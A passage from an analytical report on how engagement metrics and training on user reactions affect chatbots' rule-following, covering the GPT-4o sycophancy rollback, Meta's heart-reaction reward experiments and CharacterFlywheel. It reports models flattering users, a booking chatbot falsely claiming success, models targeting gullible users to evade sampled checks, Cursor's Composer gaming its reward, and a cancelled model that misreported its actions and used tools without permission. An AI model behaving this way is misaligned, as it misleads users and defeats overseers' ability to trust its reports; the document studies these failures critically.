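Zo also had rules, enforced by a filter that met forbidden subjects with a stock deflection. Users who repeatedly triggered it got a timeout. It was triggered most often by people who were raging at Zo or wanted sexual or romantic talk. Many of those who wanted sexual talk worked the deflections into their role-play, as if Zo were playing hard to get. Some angry users kept swearing through the timeouts, whether or not they got a reply. A rule can therefore work as intended while the message count stays high, but Microsoft did not randomise the blocks, so nobody knows how much these people would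 have written without them.

Zo's editors tried to give the bot fixed tastes, but it kept almost no memory of a conversation and often contradicted itself. This frustrated people who wanted to talk about music or celebrities, but it often pleased people who enjoyed arguing, because they believed they had changed Zo's mind. An average over all users would hide both reactions to the bot's failure to keep to a persona.

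### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users liked the new version in an A/B test. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so the update broke a written rule that applied to every conversation. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

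OpenAI published its own account on 2 May. Before a launch, the company ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety tests, hands-on trials by experienced staff, and a small A/B test. The automated tests generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the model. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests that informed the launch decision specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up facts more to track progress than to stop launches. Research on emotional reliance was under way but had not become part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against a few people's impressions, and it chose to follow the numbers, which it later called "the wrong call".

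The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI expanded its explanation over the following week. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but it would do little about flattery they keep enjoying, because long-term satisfaction still measures how users feel. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy itself. It also said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had probably contributed to the sycophancy, which the next section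 examines.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the same events for The New York Times in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, using interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. They report that engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and found that it went too far in prolonging conversations and praising the user, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

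The two accounts agree on the main points but differ in some important details:

| | OpenAI's account | The Times's reporting |
|---|---|---|
| What the A/B test showed | Users seemed to like the model | Users also returned to it daily more often |
| What the testers reported | Concern about tone and style, with sycophancy not explicitly flagged | Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
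| Cause | Several changes that may have combined, including the new feedback signal | Too much weight in training on exchanges that users liked |
| The version restored | "More balanced" | GG, the March version, which was also too sycophantic |

The second row matters most for judging the decision. If staff had already named the problem, OpenAI overruled a specific warning that the model was breaking a written rule, not just a vague unease. The Times attributes the Slack channel to three employees. On the restored version, it cites a public post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The Times reports that OpenAI went back only as far as GG because it wanted to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

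Users liked HH in the test but complained as soon as it launched. One likely reason is that each tester saw only their own conversations, where a compliment could pass for a fair opinion. After the launch, people compared notes and asked questions meant to catch the model flattering them. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have been a minority, and a version that pleases the average user can still infuriate many thousands of people.

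The episode shows that a favourable A/B test can help a rule-breaking model get launched, but it doesn't show how large the trade-off was. Neither account reports how much more often people returned to HH, or what share of its replies were sycophantic compared with GG's. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether a small rise in daily use came with a large rise in flattery or the reverse. The accounts also don't report whether the flattery got worse as conversations went on.

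Measuring adherence to the rule in the same experiment would not have taken a huge effort. Suppose 5% of the old version's replies were sycophantic and 8% of the new version's. Scoring one reply from each of about 1,060 randomly chosen conversations per group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Agreeing on what counts as sycophantic is harder, but OpenAI had already written a rule, and according to the Times, its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

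### The case for counting return visits

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for tracking whether people come back rather than how long they stay, because people who got good answers have a reason to return. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the Times that return visits show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said the company was already tracking them in early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement firm to count use by the hour, day, week and month. The move was controversial among staff at the time.

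Chai's results give the argument some support. The reward model that avoided retries barely lengthened conversations but raised retention by a quarter, as one would expect if people return for better replies rather than longer chats. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues also supports counting visits over time spent.

If the Times's sources are right, HH did better than its rivals on both daily return and users' ratings, so measuring return visits instead of session length would not have caught the problem. People may come back because a chatbot is useful, because it is pleasant, or because they have come to depend on it, and the return rate does not distinguish between these reasons.

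Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who are already lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more, so this doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them. Still, a company can't assume its most frequent users are the ones it is helping most.

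In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and more willing to push back against delusional thinking, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

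Turley's message suggests that OpenAI's product chief thought a better-behaved model was reducing engagement. It is weaker evidence that he was right, because the Times reports no A/B test that separated the effect of GPT-5's manner from that of stronger competitors, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in more than its readiness to agree. A company could also meet a target for daily users through faster replies or better answers, without loosening a rule. The article names only one of the memo's goals, so others may have concerned safety.

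### Launch decisions since the rollback

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality. It would do so based on indirect measurements or staff judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to add an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. The promise addresses the choice that went wrong in April, but OpenAI didn't specify how bad a behaviour test result must be, or how many testers must object, before it cancels a launch that users seem to want.

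*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had cancelled a major release in September 2026 because of the model's behaviour. The company had planned to launch the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but it did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test, which measure how well a model does what people want. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, even turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported the company's confirmation the same day.

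In the spring of 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress. Eighteen months later, poor results on deception helped stop the launch of a more capable model.

The decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra differed from the GPT-4o decision in more than its outcome. The public reports contrast Astra's misconduct with its abilities, but don't mention whether users had tried it in an A/B test or liked it. Customers would also resent Astra's faults once they noticed them, since few people want an agent that misreports its own work, whereas many enjoy praise. Refusing to launch a model that deceives its users is therefore an easier test of the promise than refusing to launch one that pleases them by breaking a rule.

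OpenAI's more recent documents reveal more about its behaviour tests than about how it weighs them against usage. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report from early September, has sections on obeying restrictions, deceiving users, attempts to break the model's rules over several turns, and mental-health conversations with simulated users. No heading in its chapters on safety, health, hallucination and alignment mentions sycophancy or usage metrics, though a section with a broader title could cover sycophancy.

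The order of the checks may matter as much as their content. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places alignment testing during internal deployment, before a model reaches the public and before there are any figures from outside users that could be used to justify a launch. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had to weigh testers' doubts against favourable results from an A/B test. A model that fails an early behaviour test can be stopped before it reaches an A/B test, but this protects only the rules that the early tests cover.

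Commercial incentives also differ between products. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's launch page for the model that followed the cancelled one, promises better results from less generated text, so that customers can do more within their usage limits. A customer with a usage limit has good reason to prefer a short exchange that finishes the job. Chai set out to build bots that people would want to keep talking to, and for that kind of product a longer conversation is the goal.

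## Training models on users' reactions

Companies use A/B tests to choose between finished versions of a chatbot, whereas training on users' reactions changes how the chatbot writes. OpenAI believes that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make the GPT-4o update sycophantic. Meta has published a more informative case, in which it trained three versions of one model that differed only in the weight given to a user reaction.

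### Turning hearts into a reward

Users of Meta AI, a general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of replies, often to end a conversation warmly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used these hearts to train a reward model called P[Love].

They took a million examples from live traffic. Each contained up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply and a label, which was 1 if the user gave the reply a heart and 0 otherwise. Because hearts are so rare, the researchers oversampled them until they made up 10% of the data. The reward model learned to estimate

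$$P[\text{Love}](x, y) = \Pr(\text{heart} \mid x, y),$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is the reply. Oversampling makes the estimates too high as literal probabilities, but they still work for comparing replies. Given one reply with a heart and one without, from conversations outside the training data, P[Love] scored the first higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

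P[Love] also gave low scores to some correct refusals. People rarely put a heart on a refusal, however justified, so a label of 0 can mean either a bad reply or a good one that nobody felt like rewarding. The algebra tutor's refusal at turn 11 would get the same 0 as an insult. If even a few pupils put hearts on finished solutions, the reward model learns to score solutions above refusals. The inputs that Han and colleagues list don't include a system prompt, so P[Love] could not have learned that a school wanted the refusals.

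The researchers tried removing unsafe examples from the data with a safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias, possibly because deleting hearts from harmful replies doesn't add any to refusals. They left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to protect refusals during training.

Before training a chatbot on P[Love], Han and colleagues checked whether the score could predict live behaviour. They scored ten earlier models on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the average scores with the change in the rate of heart reactions in each model's A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. They suggest using the score to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks on safety, factuality and instruction following.

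However, nobody had trained those ten models to raise the score, so the correlation doesn't show how well P[Love] would work as a training target.

### Raising the weight on hearts

The training began with a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model. For each prompt, the model drafted four replies, a reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring one became a training example. A penalty kept the model from changing too much from the original.

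Training used three reward models, each with its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model, trained on annotators' preferences, scored replies to general requests. The safety model scored replies to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and P[Love] scored replies to prompts from live traffic. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three resulting versions of the model, with at least a million prompts in each group.

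| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The smaller rise is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, and is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if every prompt were independent. Meta assigned users rather than prompts to each version, and some users give far more hearts than others.

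Han and colleagues put the fall in helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's score has no natural zero. The helpfulness model was trained with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that an annotator prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}}.$$

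If the published averages are on that scale, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time, and to the moderate version's about 52%. That is a real loss for the aggressive version, though smaller than "16%" might suggest. The paper's introduction says the gain of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which doesn't match these figures.

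Safety violations rose by 1.4 points in the moderate version and 1.3 in the aggressive one, so tripling the weight on hearts did not increase them further. The moderate version also refused fewer harmless requests, which would make sense if training had made it slightly less likely to refuse anything. That explanation fits the aggressive version less well, because its rate of false refusals was close to the baseline. The published safety rates do not include margins of error.

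Training on heart reactions may not have caused all of the damage. In the aggressive version, adding a third objective cut the weight on helpfulness from 70% to 54% and the weight on safety from 30% to 23%. Han and colleagues attribute the trade-off partly to a fixed training budget. Another version with the same extra weight on a neutral task would have shown how much of the loss came from reducing the weight on helpfulness and safety.

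The rise in "bye" is easier to explain. In the training data, replies containing the word were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. The goodbyes didn't cause the good mood. After training, the aggressive version said "bye" about four times as often as the baseline, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Even the moderate version answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

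Both versions trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on one engagement signal can therefore work against another, since a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye is unlikely to lengthen conversations. It might even be better at following a rule against engagement hooks, such as the one in the *EUDAIMONIA* benchmark. The reaction a company rewards affects which rules the chatbot follows less well. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes other biases that Meta later found in thumbs-up and continuation signals.

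### Do hearts bring people back?

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active between days 8 and 14. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and more thumbs-down votes with lower odds. If 20% of users would otherwise return, an 8% rise in the odds would bring that to 21.3%.

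The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but not for everything that might make someone likely both to give hearts and to return. A person who enjoys talking to chatbots will probably do both, whichever version they get.

Even if hearts caused people to return, the effect would be tiny. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate, and the aggressive version raised the rate by only 0.028 percentage points. If the first-day rate is also the share of replies with a heart, that increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%. The A/B test could have measured retention directly, but Han and colleagues report only the change in hearts and leave retention as a signal for future work.

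### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Meta's training made a chatbot cheerful and somewhat less helpful. Earlier research had produced much worse behaviour by simulating users who liked harmful replies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from other language models acting as users. In one setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, and the chatbot learned to give it. In another, the booking tool failed when the chatbot tried to book a ticket. Users couldn't see the error and reacted badly when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

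The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints in their background information, such as signs that they were gullible, and behaved well with everyone else. This is a serious problem for anyone who checks a sample of transcripts to see whether a chatbot follows its rules, because a random sample of 100 conversations would include about two of these users on average and would have a 13% chance of including none.

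The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though it improved scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of booking instead.

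Williams and colleagues specified the simulated users' preferences themselves, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. Their results show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common they are.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested eleven models in three of the same settings and made half of the users susceptible. Larger models exploited those users less in the therapy setting, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. They exploited them more when users asked a general-purpose chatbot for advice about smoking or other risky behaviour (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72).

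To find out why, the researchers changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between model size and harm. When they also stated explicitly that certain users were vulnerable and removed differences in writing style, the pattern came close to that of the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at detecting that someone wants approval.

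A model's behaviour before training was a poor predictor of its behaviour afterwards. Three of the five Qwen models initially treated both kinds of user alike in therapy, yet one of those three ended up more exploitative than the two smallest models. Most of the seven safety benchmarks didn't predict the harm either. A company that trains on users' reactions therefore needs to test again afterwards whether the chatbot follows its rules, in the setting where people will use it.

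Only one of these training experiments gave models an explicit rule to follow while rewarding them for popularity. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. They instructed both models to remain truthful. On social media posts, one of the models, Qwen, won 57.5% of head-to-head comparisons with its untrained version, but the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

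Harmful content increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons that El and Zou report. Both exceptions were for Llama's social media posts. Trained with the same method as Qwen, Llama had a win rate of 52.4%, while disinformation in its posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Popularity and truthfulness can therefore improve together, even when training rewards only popularity.

The paper's headline figures, a 6.3% gain in sales and a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, come from different versions of Llama, trained in different ways. The version with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in deception, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%.

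Simulated audiences can also like things that real people don't. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 56% of 925 choices. In the advice settings studied by Eshuijs and colleagues, asking the user a question raised the reward, whereas training on heart reactions from real users halved the number of follow-up questions. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a study of agents trained with simulated customers, reports that training rewards kept rising while performance on a separate test fell, because the agent had learned the quirks of one simulator.

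### Learning from what users do and write

Other reactions contain more information than a heart. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on signals such as whether programmers keep its edits and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the company could release an improved version every five hours. In A/B tests, programmers kept edits 2.3% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.1%.

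Composer still learned ways to earn reward without doing the work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the falling editing rate and changed the reward.

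Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done won't tolerate them for long. That is plausible for a coding tool, but much less so for the algebra tutor, whose pupils benefit when it breaks its rule, or for the booking assistant, whose users can't see the failure.

Written corrections can name the rule that the chatbot broke. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified user messages in the WildChat collection. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, while 26.5% repeated a request with some feedback about what to change. The researchers had a model rewrite its answers using that feedback, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. This improved personalisation and instruction following, provided they first filtered out low-quality feedback.

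*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trains models on users' follow-up messages without a reward model. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence, and complains that she wanted only one word. The method adds her complaint to the model's input and recalculates the probability of each word in its original answer. Training then makes the model less likely to write the words whose probability fell. After training on 14,000 real conversations, four models improved by 0.2 to 1.3 points on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that code can check.

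The gains are small, but they show that training on users' behaviour doesn't have to weaken rule-keeping. This training works best when the user wants the model to keep the rule. If a pupil writes "just tell me", the same method could teach the tutor that it should have given her the answer.

### Do human raters reward agreement?

The argument that reward models train chatbots to agree depends on raters preferring agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this premise in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade replies to users' claims from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), then compared the replies people had chosen with those they had rejected.

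| Dataset | How people chose | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply, as if the request were their own | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website voted between two replies, usually from different models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries chose among four replies, for a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

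Some of this agreement was appropriate. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. For replies that agreed when they should have objected, the gap was only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

Some cases were worse than the average. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This could be because someone voting on a reply to her own message may pick the one she likes, whereas an annotator in a study of values may think harder about what a good reply would be. But the datasets also contain different conversations. Community Alignment has a larger share of moral questions and claims about the self, and HH-RLHF is mostly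 factual, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

Ties shrink the gap, so a small gap can also understate the preference. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, people chose it 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Training can magnify a consistent preference of that size. Meta's users were twice as likely to put a heart on a reply containing "bye", and the aggressive version used the word four times as often.

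Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the three datasets, so they don't know how much sycophancy each would produce. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model with LLM judges whose grading criteria either favoured or discouraged values such as supportiveness. The difference in inappropriate agreement between the two groups grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 3.0 after 1,000. They deliberately chose values likely to produce the effect, but the growth shows why a weak signal in the data can matter more after training.

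### Why a comparison is not a reaction

These findings about preference data don't carry over directly to hearts or thumbs. In a comparison, both replies answer the same message, so the fact that a user is saying goodbye can't favour either one. Hearts lack this control, so P[Love] could be high because a happy conversation is ending rather than because the reply is good.

Annotators judge every comparison they are given, while Meta's users chose when to react and did so for one reply in a thousand. A preference dataset therefore includes judgments of dull replies and correct refusals, both of which almost never receive a heart reaction.

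Han and colleagues tested part of this difference. They took pairs of replies that annotators had compared, kept one reply at random from each pair, and labelled it as accepted or rejected. A reward model trained on these single replies was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on full pairs. Lacking a second reply is therefore a minor problem when there is plenty of data. But the labels still came from annotators who had judged every pair, so the test didn't measure what happens when most people stay silent.

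Users are also easier to target than annotators. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general. In a live product, the model has just read the messages, and perhaps the stored profile, of the person who will react. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that adding such a profile increased inappropriate agreement, though their experiment belongs with the later tests of user pressure. The side-by-side choices that ChatGPT sometimes offers resemble annotation in that the user compares replies to the same message, but the user is still the person the model has been talking to.

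### Long conversations

None of these experiments trained a chatbot on users' reactions and then tested whether it kept to a standing rule through a long conversation. P[Love] could take ten turns of history as input, but Han and colleagues scored safety and helpfulness on fixed sets of prompts. Conversations in the main experiments by Williams and colleagues lasted one or two turns. They also tried training over up to ten steps, but the process was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than the short version. El and Zou gave their models a rule about truthfulness, but each test was a single message.

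Two other studies use part of the design. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains an assistant on a simulated user's average rating over several turns, but evaluates it with checklists for individual tasks. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tracks lasting instructions, such as a user's preferred language or a ban on bullet points, from one session to the next. Violations fell as the satisfaction score rose, but the two were likely to move together because the researchers calculated satisfaction from a set of rules instead of asking a user.

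Meta's three versions differed only in the weight on heart reactions, so they would have suited the missing test well. Giving each version the tutor's system prompt and the same thirty messages from a pupil would have shown whether a heavier weight made the model break the rule sooner.

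## Meta's character chatbots, where both were measured

Meta also tracked both engagement and rule-keeping in a single family of models. These models powered the characters in AI Studio, which launched in the United States on 29 July 2024 (Meta, 2024). Anyone could use AI Studio to create a chatbot with a chosen name, personality and tone, and share it on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. In August 2026 Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters, though existing ones remain active.

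Meta called the programme CharacterFlywheel. Meta's researchers built fifteen versions of the chatbot between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before the public launch and eight after, and published the results in 2026. In each cycle they collected conversations, asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging, trained reward models on those choices, and used the reward models to improve the next version.

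The standing rule in these conversations is the character's description. If someone creates a sarcastic chef, the chef should still be sarcastic at turn 30.

### Breadth and depth

Meta ran a seven-day A/B test for every new version, usually with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the current one. It reported two engagement metrics. Let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if user $i$ engaged with the chatbot on day $d$ and 0 otherwise, and let $S_i$ be the user's total activity over the week, such as the number of messages sent. For a group of $n$ users,

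$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} Y_{i,d}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i},$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if the user did anything at all that week. Breadth is the average share of days on which people used the chatbot. Depth is the average amount of activity among those who used it at least once. The published results are percentage changes, so a rise of 8.8% in breadth would take an average of 2 days a week to about 2.2.

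Depth can mislead because the new version may change who counts as a user. Suppose 200 people in the control group send 30 messages each. In the test group, another 200 do the same, but the new chatbot also attracts 50 people who send 5 each. The average per active user is then 25 messages instead of 30, so depth drops 17% even though nobody has written less. Breadth would rise, so the two metrics need to be read together.

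The table combines Meta's main results. The breadth and depth columns show changes from the model then in use, while the other columns show each version's own scores.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Instruction violations | IFEval score | False refusals, internal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2 | +0.8% | +3.2% | 26.6% | 59.2% | 20.4% |
| V3 | +0.4% | +2.6% | 22.6% | 68.6% | 18.9% |
| V4 | +0.6% | +2.1% | 17.9% | 70.3% | 17.0% |
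| V5 | – | – | 22.2% | 74.4% | 29.0% |
| V6 | – | – | 13.7% | 84.8% | 23.6% |
| V7 | – | – | 7.5% | 84.8% | 22.0% |
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 5.8% | 81.1% | 21.5% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | – | 83.1% | 19.8% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | – | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | – | 85.9% | 17.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | – | 83.7% | 15.5% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | – | 85.5% | 19.1% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | – | 86.7% | 13.0% |
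| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | – | – | 14.6% |

Meta counts seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch as improvements. Seven did improve on each metric, but the exception was V8 for breadth and V12 for depth. Six versions improved on both, and for four of them (V10, V11, V13 and V14) both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. V13's record gain in depth came right after V12, the only version in which depth fell. If Meta compared V13 with V12, V13's gain in depth over V11 was closer to 16%.

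Some of the engagement came from images. V9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only chatbot, about as much as V9's entire gain. V10 began adding images without users asking for them, and Meta credits this with most of that version's gain. A new feature can increase engagement without changing how well the chatbot stays in character.

### How far violations fell

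To test adherence, Meta had staff and domain experts chat with the characters and challenge them mildly. An LLM judge decided whether each reply broke the character's instructions. Violations included using the wrong tone, losing a personality trait and refusing to discuss an appropriate subject. The share of replies with violations fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8, with one setback at V5.

Language models have difficulty judging role-play. *PersonaEval* (2025) tested whether LLM judges could identify which character was speaking in a dialogue, and concluded that they were not yet "human enough" to evaluate role-play. Newer judges do better. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a GPT-5.1 judge's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose own scores correlated at 0.88. In any case, Meta's trend is more reliable than its exact percentages, because a judge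 that made the same mistakes throughout could not have produced so large a fall by itself. But the judge could have exaggerated the fall if later versions broke character in subtler ways that it missed.

Meta's 5.8% probably understates what a determined user could achieve, because the challenges were mild. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), which tests how well models play assigned personas, found much lower adherence when a chat partner nudged them out of character than in single-turn surveys.

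Meta also did not break the violation rate down by turn. If violations were independent, 45% of ten-turn conversations would contain one, compared with 5.8% if violations clustered completely. The published rate cannot show whether characters follow their rules well for five turns and then get worse.

On a broader set of test conversations, Meta reports a smaller drop in the violation rate, from about 27% in V1 to 16% in V15. The two series begin at almost the same level but end far apart. The chatbot may have improved most in the kind of conversation that annotators had, since similar conversations supplied its training data. Or adherence may have slipped after V8, as the large engagement gains began. Violation rates for V9 to V15 on the original test would have distinguished between these explanations.

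### Did the two aims really go together?

Meta's researchers conclude that optimising for engagement and for instruction-following "need not be in conflict". That is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, because over the whole programme people used the chatbot more and it broke character less.

The direct evidence is thin, though, because the detailed violation series stops at V8, the first version deployed after the launch. Only V3, V4 and V8 have both an A/B result and a known change in the violation rate. Violations fell by 4.0, 4.7 and 1.7 percentage points respectively. Depth rose in all three, but only V3's gain of 2.6% has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly. None had a clear gain in breadth. The table gives no violation rate for V11, V13 or V14, the versions that made the programme a commercial success.

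Annotators mainly judged how engaging the replies were, but they also labelled violations and rewrote replies that didn't fit the character. This gave the chatbot separate training data for following its instructions. Its progress shows that a team can improve engagement and adherence by working on both, but not that a chatbot trained only for engagement will learn to follow its instructions. Meta could have tested whether engagement training is enough by training one version without the violation labels and corrections.

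The team ran A/B tests that changed one part of the training at a time. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations, instead of older ones, raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. A different training algorithm raised breadth by 1.5%. Meta reports only the engagement results of these tests, so it is unclear how either change affected violations.

The kind of rule helps explain the agreement. Someone who creates a sarcastic chef chatbot presumably wants sarcasm, so a chatbot that stays in character pleases its user, unlike a tutor that withholds an answer. Evidence from character chatbots is therefore most relevant to rules that users want the chatbot to follow.

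Higher engagement can also offset an improvement in adherence. If each version was compared with the one before and the gains lasted, the changes in depth from V8 to V15 compound to an increase of about 74%, so a user who once received 100 replies would now receive 174. In the broader test, the violation rate fell from 27% to 16%. At those rates, the user would see about as many violations as before (28 versus 27), even though each reply is less likely to contain one. This is a rough illustration, because testers and ordinary users have different conversations and the depth metric may not count messages alone.

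### What IFEval adds

Meta also supports its conclusion with scores on IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with instructions such as writing more than 400 words, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Meta reports that the chatbot's score rose from 59.2% in V2 to 84.8% in V7. The Llama model on which V7 was based scored 87.5%, so the programme had not improved the model's ability to follow such instructions. If V2 came from a comparable base, early training had badly damaged this ability and later training mostly restored it. By V14 the score was 86.7%, 0.8 points below the Llama model.

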